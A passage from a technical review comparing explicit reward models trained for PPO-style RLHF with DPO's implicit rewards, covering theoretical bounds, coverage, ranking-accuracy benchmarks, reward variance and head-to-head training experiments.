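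The dense part of the policy's target also comes from the reference model and the features, not from people's votes. A learner that calculated this part separately and subtracted it would again have only k weights to find, but the lower bound for DPO is derived as if this part were unknown. The reward model therefore makes the same problem easier here without adding information.

The construction is also narrow in that it fixes the second token's weights in advance and makes the second token always repeat the first. The theorems don't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues think the intuition carries over. In a small check with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, they found that an ordinary reward model generalised better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. This supports their conclusion, but it is weaker support for the proposed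 mechanism because the reward model had no special method for exploiting sparsity.

### The number of features

Earlier bounds by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, depend on how many features each model uses. Rewards are weighted sums of d_R features and lie between 0 and 1. The policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to a normalising constant. The loss from having limited data is then of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO. With 1,000 features each and β at 0.1, again ignoring constants, the bounds are:

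| Comparisons | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The two-stage method has the better bound when data are scarce, but DPO's bound is better with enough data. DPO needs more data to reach that point if the policy requires more features than the reward. The DPO bound also assumes that the policy's features can express everything the reward's features can, so this analysis doesn't cover cases where the policy is simpler to learn than the reward.

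These figures leave out a gap in reward that depends on how policies are measured. Nika and colleagues compare each policy with the one that has the highest average reward without a KL penalty, although both methods are trained with the penalty, so even a perfectly trained policy falls short. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal penalised policy had an average reward of 1.10, which is 0.90 below the maximum, without any error in either method. Shi and colleagues avoid this gap by including the penalty in their measure.

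The apparent effect of β depends on the performance measure. A smaller β reduces the performance lost to the penalty but raises the d_P/(βn) term in DPO's bound. A β of order √(d_P/n) balances the two and gives DPO a bound of order √(d_P/n). Both methods then improve with data at the same rate, and their bounds differ only in the number of features. Nika and colleagues point out that the two-stage method could set β to zero to avoid losing any performance to the penalty. In practice, the policy would then have no penalty to keep it away from answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Nika and colleagues' full bound also includes a factor for how well the comparisons cover the reward's features, which can be large when the data is poor.

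They also consider the case where no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. The two-stage method then has an error that more data can't remove, whereas DPO can reduce its error by lowering β as the dataset grows. This agrees with the result of Shi and colleagues for a weak reward model and an adequate policy.

### Coverage

Training may lead a policy to give answers unlike those that people compared. Coverage measures how well the data include the kinds of answer the policy may come to give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) assume that the compared answers come from the reference model, and define coverage by the largest ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.1, a policy that always gives this answer has a ratio of 10 for that answer.

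Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every answer a reasonable probability. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee of good performance, while local coverage is enough for the two-stage method.

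Their counterexample has three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose it gives the other two a probability of 0.5 each, their true rewards are equal, and β is 0.1. The best policy is then the reference model. If the implicit rewards of those two answers are both too low by 0.1, the gap between them is still zero, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But each answer's probability falls by a factor of e, to 0.18, and the remaining 0.63 goes to the third answer, which was never in a comparison. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model gives that answer zero probability.

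A reward model may have just as little information about the third answer. But the two-stage method calculates the KL penalty on answers the policy has just generated, so the penalty rises at once if the policy starts giving the third answer. DPO applies its version of the penalty only to the stored answers.

The two-stage method would also fail if the reward model could give the unknown answer an unlimited score, so this protection depends on developers bounding the scores, which they can do by clipping or normalising them. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, Song and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence is 20. Even within that bound, the best policy for such scores could make an answer up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable as the reference model does. Local coverage is a weaker requirement than global coverage, but it may still be hard to meet.

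The counterexample also shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* objects that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that policy. In the paper's own example, the reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, which is about as good as coverage can be, but DPO still lowers the average reward because the policy network can't represent what the data imply.

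Poor coverage of individual answers is not always harmful. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 answers shared 16 features, and the comparisons involved only 50 of the answers. Both methods correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was among the other 50. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers without any evidence that they were good. Language models share a great deal between answers, so their data need to cover the right kinds of answer, not the exact wording.

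### Getting coverage without a reward model

If DPO falls short because it lacks a penalty on newly generated answers, that penalty can be added without a reward model. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty on new answers from the policy, which don't need labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4 per cent. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO.

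HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the same task. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward may generalise better, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

Labelling the fresh answers can help much more, at least in theory. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO as a series of rounds, with the policy updated after each. If each round is large enough, the new policy is closer to the best one and generates more informative pairs for the next round.

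Using a related measure of coverage, C, they prove that any method limited to comparisons of the starting policy's answers needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error to ε. Online DPO needs about C × log(1/ε). If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the limited method needs 10 million comparisons and online DPO needs about 4,600, ignoring constants.

Both figures apply to training without a reward model, so this gap comes entirely from fresh sampling. The lower bound applies to DPO and also to a reward model fitted only to the original comparisons, since its scores add no new preferences. Kim and colleagues assume that the labels on fresh pairs follow people's true preferences, which may not hold when a reward model supplies them. They also assume that the policy network can represent the best policy, so their result doesn't conflict with the example in which online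 DPO stays at the reference model.

### Applying the theorems to large networks

The bounds that depend on the number of features are hard to apply to a large language model. If every parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model counted as a feature, 100,000 comparisons would give the two-stage method a bound of about 265, but no policy can be worse than the best by more than 1, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer comparisons than dimensions, and conclude that the two-stage method has the smaller loss there. But in that range neither bound excludes any possible loss. The effective number of features is surely much smaller than the number of parameters, but there is no agreed way to count it.

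Applying the four cases of Shi and colleagues requires knowing whether the network can represent the best policy, though it requires no counting. For human preferences over open-ended answers, nobody knows what the best policy is. The theorems also assume exact optimisation, so they don't cover training runs that stop early or settle in a poor solution.

Mathematical results are well suited to disproving general claims. One counterexample refutes the claim that DPO and the two-stage method are always equivalent, and another refutes the claim that a reward model can only make the policy worse. Experimenters can also use these results to choose what to vary. Shi and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Large, treating an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and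 output layer.

The two-stage method did better than online DPO with the weak policy, and worse with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts. It also did worse when both were weak. In the test with the weak policy, however, the two-stage method used the true reward, so its advantage would probably have been smaller with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.

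## Tests of how accurately explicit and implicit rewards rank answers

The theorems show that explicit and implicit rewards can differ, but not by how much in a real language model. To measure the difference, researchers take two copies of the same model and train one as an explicit reward model and the other with DPO, using the same comparisons for both. They then use each to score new pairs of answers that people or a stronger model have already judged. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

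An answer's implicit reward is the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by β. Suppose DPO has raised the preferred answer's log-probability from −120 to −118 and the rejected answer's from −96 to −95. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ranking is correct, even though the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected answer.

An accuracy of 100 per cent is often impossible. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on some older sets of human comparisons at 60 to 70 per cent, because the labellers often disagreed.

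### The first comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how DPO compares with an explicit reward on unfamiliar data, though their early results suggested that the two were similar. Results from RewardBench, the first public toolkit for testing reward models, were more mixed. Lambert and colleagues used it to score over 80 models and found that DPO-trained ones did badly on the test sets of older preference datasets.

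RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-70B scored within four points of each other on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. On the older test sets, the explicit model scored 75.3 per cent and the DPO model 52.8. The kind of reward may not have caused this gap, because the models also differed in size and starting model, and the explicit model may have been trained on data more similar to those test sets.

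By contrast, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that DPO-trained models did better than comparable explicit reward models on a second benchmark, *RM-Bench*. They tested nearly 40 reward models on answers that differed in small factual details, and varied the length and formatting separately.

An explicit reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

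Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from the same three language models, each time on one of three preference datasets, and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments, which is effectively a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most, so the gap was consistent but fairly small.

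Two other tests each changed one thing from training. In one, the explicit and implicit rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then used to rank summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same dataset as in training, but a different language model wrote the answers. The explicit reward ranked answers more accurately in both tests.

### Representations and tokens

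By 2025 the accuracy gap between explicit and implicit rewards was well known but hard to explain, since the two can share a starting model, a dataset and a loss function. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to how each reward turns the network's output into a score.

As a language model reads text, it produces a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that reflects much of the text's meaning. To predict the next token, it compares this list with a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation of the finished answer, without using the table. An implicit reward depends on the table because it adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

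This affects what a reward learns from each comparison. If training adjusts only the weights in the sum, one step on a pair changes the explicit reward of some other answer by:

change = learning rate × w × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Here h is the hidden representation, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and w is larger when the reward currently ranks the pair incorrectly. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's, and wording affects the score only through the representation.

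The corresponding formula for an implicit reward has a term for every pair of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. In the terms for the preferred answer, matching tokens in similar contexts raise the new answer's reward. Different tokens can lower it, most likely when either would have fitted in the other's place. For example, training on a preferred answer that uses one synonym can lower the reward of a new answer that uses another, because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the other. Related effects can also lower the probability of the preferred answers themselves, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

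Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers: "yes", "sure", "never" and "no". In the training data, people preferred "yes" to "no", and the other two answers did not appear. For the implicit reward, suppose training has raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1 and lowered those of "no" by 1, relative to "sure" and "never". For the explicit reward, suppose the model represents each answer by a single number for agreement, which is 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −0.9 for "never" and −1 for "no", and training has given this number a weight of 0.5.

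| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred in training) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| no (rejected in training) | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 | −0.50 |
| sure (unseen) | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.45 |
| never (unseen) | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 | −0.45 |

Although "sure" means nearly the same as "yes", its implicit reward has fallen and is exactly equal to that of "never". The explicit reward ranks the unseen pair correctly, but only because the representation already placed "sure" near "yes".

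### The unseen-token theorem

Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever certain conditions hold. If neither answer in a test pair appeared in training, the implicit reward gives both the same score however long training lasts, so its accuracy on these pairs is exactly 50 per cent, with each tie counting as half. An explicit reward trained for long enough ranks these pairs at least as accurately as the weighting of the representation that separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin.

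In the proof, a comparison between two one-token answers changes only those two tokens' rows in the table, so the rows for unseen tokens stay the same. Any change in the normalising constant affects all answers to the prompt equally.

The conditions are narrow. Every answer is one token long, the hidden representations stay fixed during training, and both rewards can fit the training data perfectly. Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training data, and training normally changes the representations. The result also applies to new answers, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work proving that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers are the same as in training.

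### Agreeing in different words

To see whether the effect occurs in ordinary training, Razin and colleagues trained every parameter of four small language models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed (e.g. "A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed (e.g. "My judgement: no"). They tested the models on these answers and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

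Both rewards ranked every original pair correctly, including pairs from prompts not used in training. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked about 2 per cent correctly. Changing the learning rate and β made little difference.

An accuracy of 2 per cent is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned a pattern that ranked the answers in the wrong order. The wording of the paraphrases is probably part of the reason. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training answers and none of the preferred ones. A reward that learned to score answers lower for starting with "My" would therefore penalise the agreeing paraphrases. This fits the proposed mechanism well, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50 per cent.

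### Six models on realistic data

The main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset, and separately on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. They tested the rewards on held-out pairs from the same dataset, pairs with similar content in different wording, and pairs from another domain. For the chat-trained rewards, the reworded pairs were paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of the test answers, and the other domains were mathematics and code.

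The table gives average accuracies and reward margins. The margin is the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| General chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
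| General chat | Different domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Mathematics | Different domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The explicit reward was more accurate on reworded answers in both settings. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the chat results support this less clearly than the mathematics results. In chat, rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4. Each kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. The implicit reward was worse on the reworded chat answers mainly because it was already about ten points behind on the original ones.

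Razin and colleagues also suggest that the earlier gap arose because held-out pairs from the same dataset express familiar kinds of content in new words, which makes them a mild test of rewording. But Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out pairs. The amount of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues went through their data once for the explicit reward and twice for DPO, while Razin and colleagues went through a small sample five times, until both rewards ranked over 99 per cent of the training pairs correctly. In a check with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues also found that the explicit reward's advantage grew as comparisons became scarcer.

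In the mathematics setting, the explicit reward ranked 98.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 51.5 per cent for the implicit reward. The reworded pairs in this setting came from RewardBench, which matches reference solutions with incorrect solutions written by a language model. A reward could rank such pairs correctly based on the style of the reference solutions, so the explicit reward's high score does not necessarily reflect an ability to detect mathematical errors.

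On unfamiliar domains, the implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the explicit one. After training on chat, the implicit reward ranked 73.7 per cent of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, against 51.3 per cent for the explicit reward, and 83.0 per cent of the code pairs, against 75.4. On RewardMATH the two tied at about 59 per cent. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward was again more accurate on code, at 74.0 per cent against 60.4, while both did slightly worse than guessing on chat. The proposed mechanism explains why an explicit reward should have no special advantage in a new domain, but Razin and colleagues leave open why an implicit reward should have one.

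### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Some researchers had suggested another cause, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also learn to write good answers. Razin and colleagues prove that it need not. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's total probability of answering correctly satisfies:

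policy's probability of a correct answer ≤ reference model's probability × exp(δ/β)

The policy can rank every pair correctly and still answer correctly at most about once in 45,000 attempts if the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, β is 0.1 and the margin is 1. The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and rescaling. A very improbable answer can therefore have a high implicit reward.

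The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find one. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. They trained both rewards on 1,000 networks of ten points, with a valid cycle as the preferred answer and an invalid ordering of the points as the rejected one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent.

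The DPO-trained policy made one attempt to write a cycle for each of 1,200 networks and failed every time, although its implicit reward could be used to check cycles almost perfectly. If a network has only one cycle, a random ordering of its ten points is correct about once in 181,000 tries, so the failures can't rule out a small improvement over chance, but they do show that the policy could not write cycles reliably.

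This is strong evidence against the idea that implicit rewards must be less accurate whenever writing an answer is harder than checking it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether the extra difficulty of writing affects the quality of the finished policies.

They also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test two smaller differences that could give the explicit reward an advantage. The explicit reward uses only the representation of the complete answer, and it involves no reference model. The pattern stayed the same when they averaged the explicit reward over the representations at every token, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

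Another kind of explicit reward supports their account more directly. They asked a language model whether an answer was correct and used its probability of replying "Yes" as the score. This reward uses the token table but looks up "Yes" for every answer, so it can't depend on the answer's own tokens in the way an implicit reward does. After training on chat, it scored 71.4 per cent on held-out pairs and 66.6 per cent on reworded ones, much closer to the ordinary explicit reward than to the implicit one.

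### Rewards for different preferences

Most of these tests assume that the same answer is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether rewards can follow a preference stated in the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and a prompt suited to each answer. For example, the terse, formal answer should rank highest if the user wants a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and the chatty one if the user wants to explain it to teenagers.

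The closest comparison in their results is between two models from the Tulu 3 family that share a starting model:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu-3-8B trained with DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The strongest explicit reward model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70.0 per cent of pairs correctly. This fits the general pattern, but the comparison is not controlled. The models in the benchmark had different training data, and Zhou and Li match the two Tulu models only by starting model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the kind of reward.

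Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed exactly the same. The two DPO-trained models kept the same ranking 58.8 and 55.9 per cent of the time, more often than several of the explicit reward models. The account by Razin and colleagues is about unfamiliar wording in the answers, so this result doesn't contradict it.

### Accuracy and learning speed

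A more accurate reward should produce a better policy, and Lin and colleagues found some direct evidence that it does. After training Gemma-2B with DPO, they ran two rounds of online DPO, using either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward to choose the preferred answers. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 with the explicit reward and to 11.1 with the implicit one. The gain is useful, but it was measured on only one small model and one benchmark.

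Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over answers the policy is likely to give.

For example, suppose a policy gives answers A and B almost half the time each, and answer C once in 10,000 times. C is the best answer and A the worst. One reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 0.01 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Another scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5, which ranks B above C, so its accuracy is 67 per cent. But the policy hardly ever produces C, and the first model barely distinguishes A from B. Early in training, it therefore pushes the policy towards B about a hundred times more weakly than the second model does.

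Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least of order 1/∛V, where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, because the inaccurate one gives a very high score to a single good answer. The second proof treats the probability of each answer as a separate adjustable number, which is much simpler than a real language model. Both results assume exact gradients.

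Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of stored answers and answers that the policy had written. They also built a sixth by squeezing the true scores together while keeping their order. The table shows three of the six, along with the true reward, after putting all the scores on a common scale:

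| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on stored answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect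 accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the most variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. When a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, only accuracy matters, since a perfectly accurate reward always picks the best.

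The table also shows a problem with using benchmark accuracy to measure how well a reward model guides a policy. Of the two learned models, the one trained only on stored answers was more accurate on stored answers but less accurate on the answers the policy wrote. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination worked poorly for training. Most comparisons between explicit and implicit rewards also use stored answers, so they measure only indirectly how well a reward guides a particular policy.

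The explicit reward had the larger margin in every row of the six-model table, which suggests another advantage in reinforcement learning. But those margins were also measured on stored answers, and a large margin helps only if the order is right. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chat-trained explicit reward had a slightly larger margin than the implicit one (1.09 against 1.06) but ranked barely half the pairs correctly. Ordinary DPO doesn't use its implicit reward for reinforcement learning, so a small margin would slow training only if developers used that reward to score new answers for a policy.

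## Experiments that train with PPO and DPO on the same data

Developers care more about how good the trained policy's own answers are than about how well a reward ranks stored ones. To compare PPO and DPO on this, researchers train one copy of a model with each method, using the same comparisons, and judge the answers each copy writes. The two training runs differ in the kind of reward, the source of the training answers, and the optimiser, which is the procedure that turns a training signal into changes to the policy. A better result for PPO therefore doesn't show that its reward model was responsible, though some of the experiments contain clues about the cause.

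### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in 2023, on three tasks. In the simplest, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. In that case PPO had the true reward and newly generated answers, so its optimiser or settings must explain the gap.

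The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The DPO and PPO policies both started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO. People who compared the two policies' Reddit summaries chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points, so DPO's lead was probably real but may have been small.

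For the third task, dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO policy. They tried someone else's published PPO model, but could not get it to beat a base model with no preference training. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better, which is useful evidence about DPO but not really about PPO.

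### Results that favoured PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on every task they tried. They also argued that DPO has a built-in weakness. Like Song and colleagues, they proved that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an answer that appears in none of the training comparisons.

Training may not produce such a policy even if one exists, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some answers outside the data too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

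In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. If both answers in a pair were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred, and otherwise the safer one did. Separate models then scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a published model:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
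| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on fresh answers labelled by a reward model | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The first DPO run trailed PPO by 44 points in safety, but changes to the data and the starting model closed nearly all of this gap. DPO's low helpfulness also comes partly from the data. Only the pairs of two safe answers had labels that reflected helpfulness, and removing them lowered DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. Xu and colleagues used the version without these pairs in their main comparison, which exaggerates PPO's advantage in helpfulness. The DPO run that kept them was more helpful than PPO from the original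 starting model, though much less safe. PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers scored higher on helpfulness than any version of DPO, and only DPO on fresh answers matched its safety.

On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's better in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, PPO won 58 per cent, the same share in which people had preferred DPO's summaries in 2023.

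The largest differences were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 22.4 per cent after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and Xu and colleagues report that it wrote many meaningless snippets. The zero score means the training run broke down, so the gap is a poor guide to how far DPO normally trails PPO. On APPS, another programming benchmark, they used DPO to train the model mostly on programs it had written. DPO lowered the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6 to 34.2 per cent, while PPO raised it to 44.4 per cent. Test cases supplied the training signal for both methods, so PPO's advantage in programming can't have come from a learned reward model.

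### How much PPO's settings matter

PPO's results on code depended heavily on three settings. The first concerns the advantage, the difference between how well an answer turned out and what the value model predicted. Normalising the advantages rescales them within each batch so that updates have a consistent size. Xu and colleagues also used much larger batches, and let the reference model drift slowly towards the current policy. They added these changes one at a time:

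| Training | APPS, introductory problems | Dialogue, score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 0.718 |

On APPS, the ranking depended on the version of PPO. The basic version scored 16 points below DPO, and the final version scored 10 points above it. On dialogue, the version hardly affected the ranking, since even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611.

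The moving reference model also changes the objective. Because it follows the policy, PPO could move further from its starting point for the same KL penalty. The proof that PPO and DPO share an optimum assumes that both use the same fixed reference model.

### Smaller gaps across more abilities

The Tulu 2.5 experiments of 2024 covered a wider range of abilities, again with the same starting models and data for both methods. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. These differences are much smaller than those Xu and colleagues found.

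The Tulu researchers also compared 14 preference datasets and found that changing the dataset made more difference than changing the algorithm. Varied synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of an answer worked best, and the quality of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the answers.

Lambert, who took part in the project, described the rest in his newsletter, Interconnects (2024). Switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points to the overall score. Training a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model then improved some benchmarks but not others, and adding more reasoning prompts brought no reliable gain. If PPO's lead came mainly from the accuracy of its reward model, a much larger reward model should have helped more consistently. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a larger reward model doesn't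 necessarily provide a better training signal.

### Giving every method the same tuning budget

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to remove the effect of unequal tuning. They compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs, all with a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, and gave each algorithm the same computing budget. A larger Gemma model then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's. These are some of the win rates:

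| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with fresh sampling | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler relative of PPO that doesn't limit the size of each step. It used the same reward model as PPO and also trained on fresh answers, but did 10 or 11 points better. Changing only the optimiser therefore made as much difference as switching from PPO to DPO. PPO's poor result counts against PPO but not against explicit rewards, since REINFORCE and GRPO also use them and did about as well as DPO.

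The DPO in this study also collected new preferences during training, so its result doesn't apply to DPO on a fixed dataset. With 200 prompts per comparison, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so PPO's deficit is fairly convincing, but the results are too imprecise to rank the other three.

An equal budget doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. Spangher and colleagues searched three values for each of three settings, which for PPO were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the randomness of its sampling. They did not vary batch size or the normalisation of advantages, which had made most of the difference in the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, so they may have missed better settings for PPO.

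### Newer models

Many recent experiments use GRPO instead of PPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, using a program to check final answers, and on general requests, using a reward model. GRPO beat DPO on fixed data in both settings. The DPO pairs came from the starting model's own answers and were labelled by the same program or reward model that GRPO used, so the source of the judgements can't explain the gap. Online DPO, which samples new answers during training, did about as well as GRPO. In *CroCo* (2026), however, DPO on fixed data did better than online DPO on Danish tasks.

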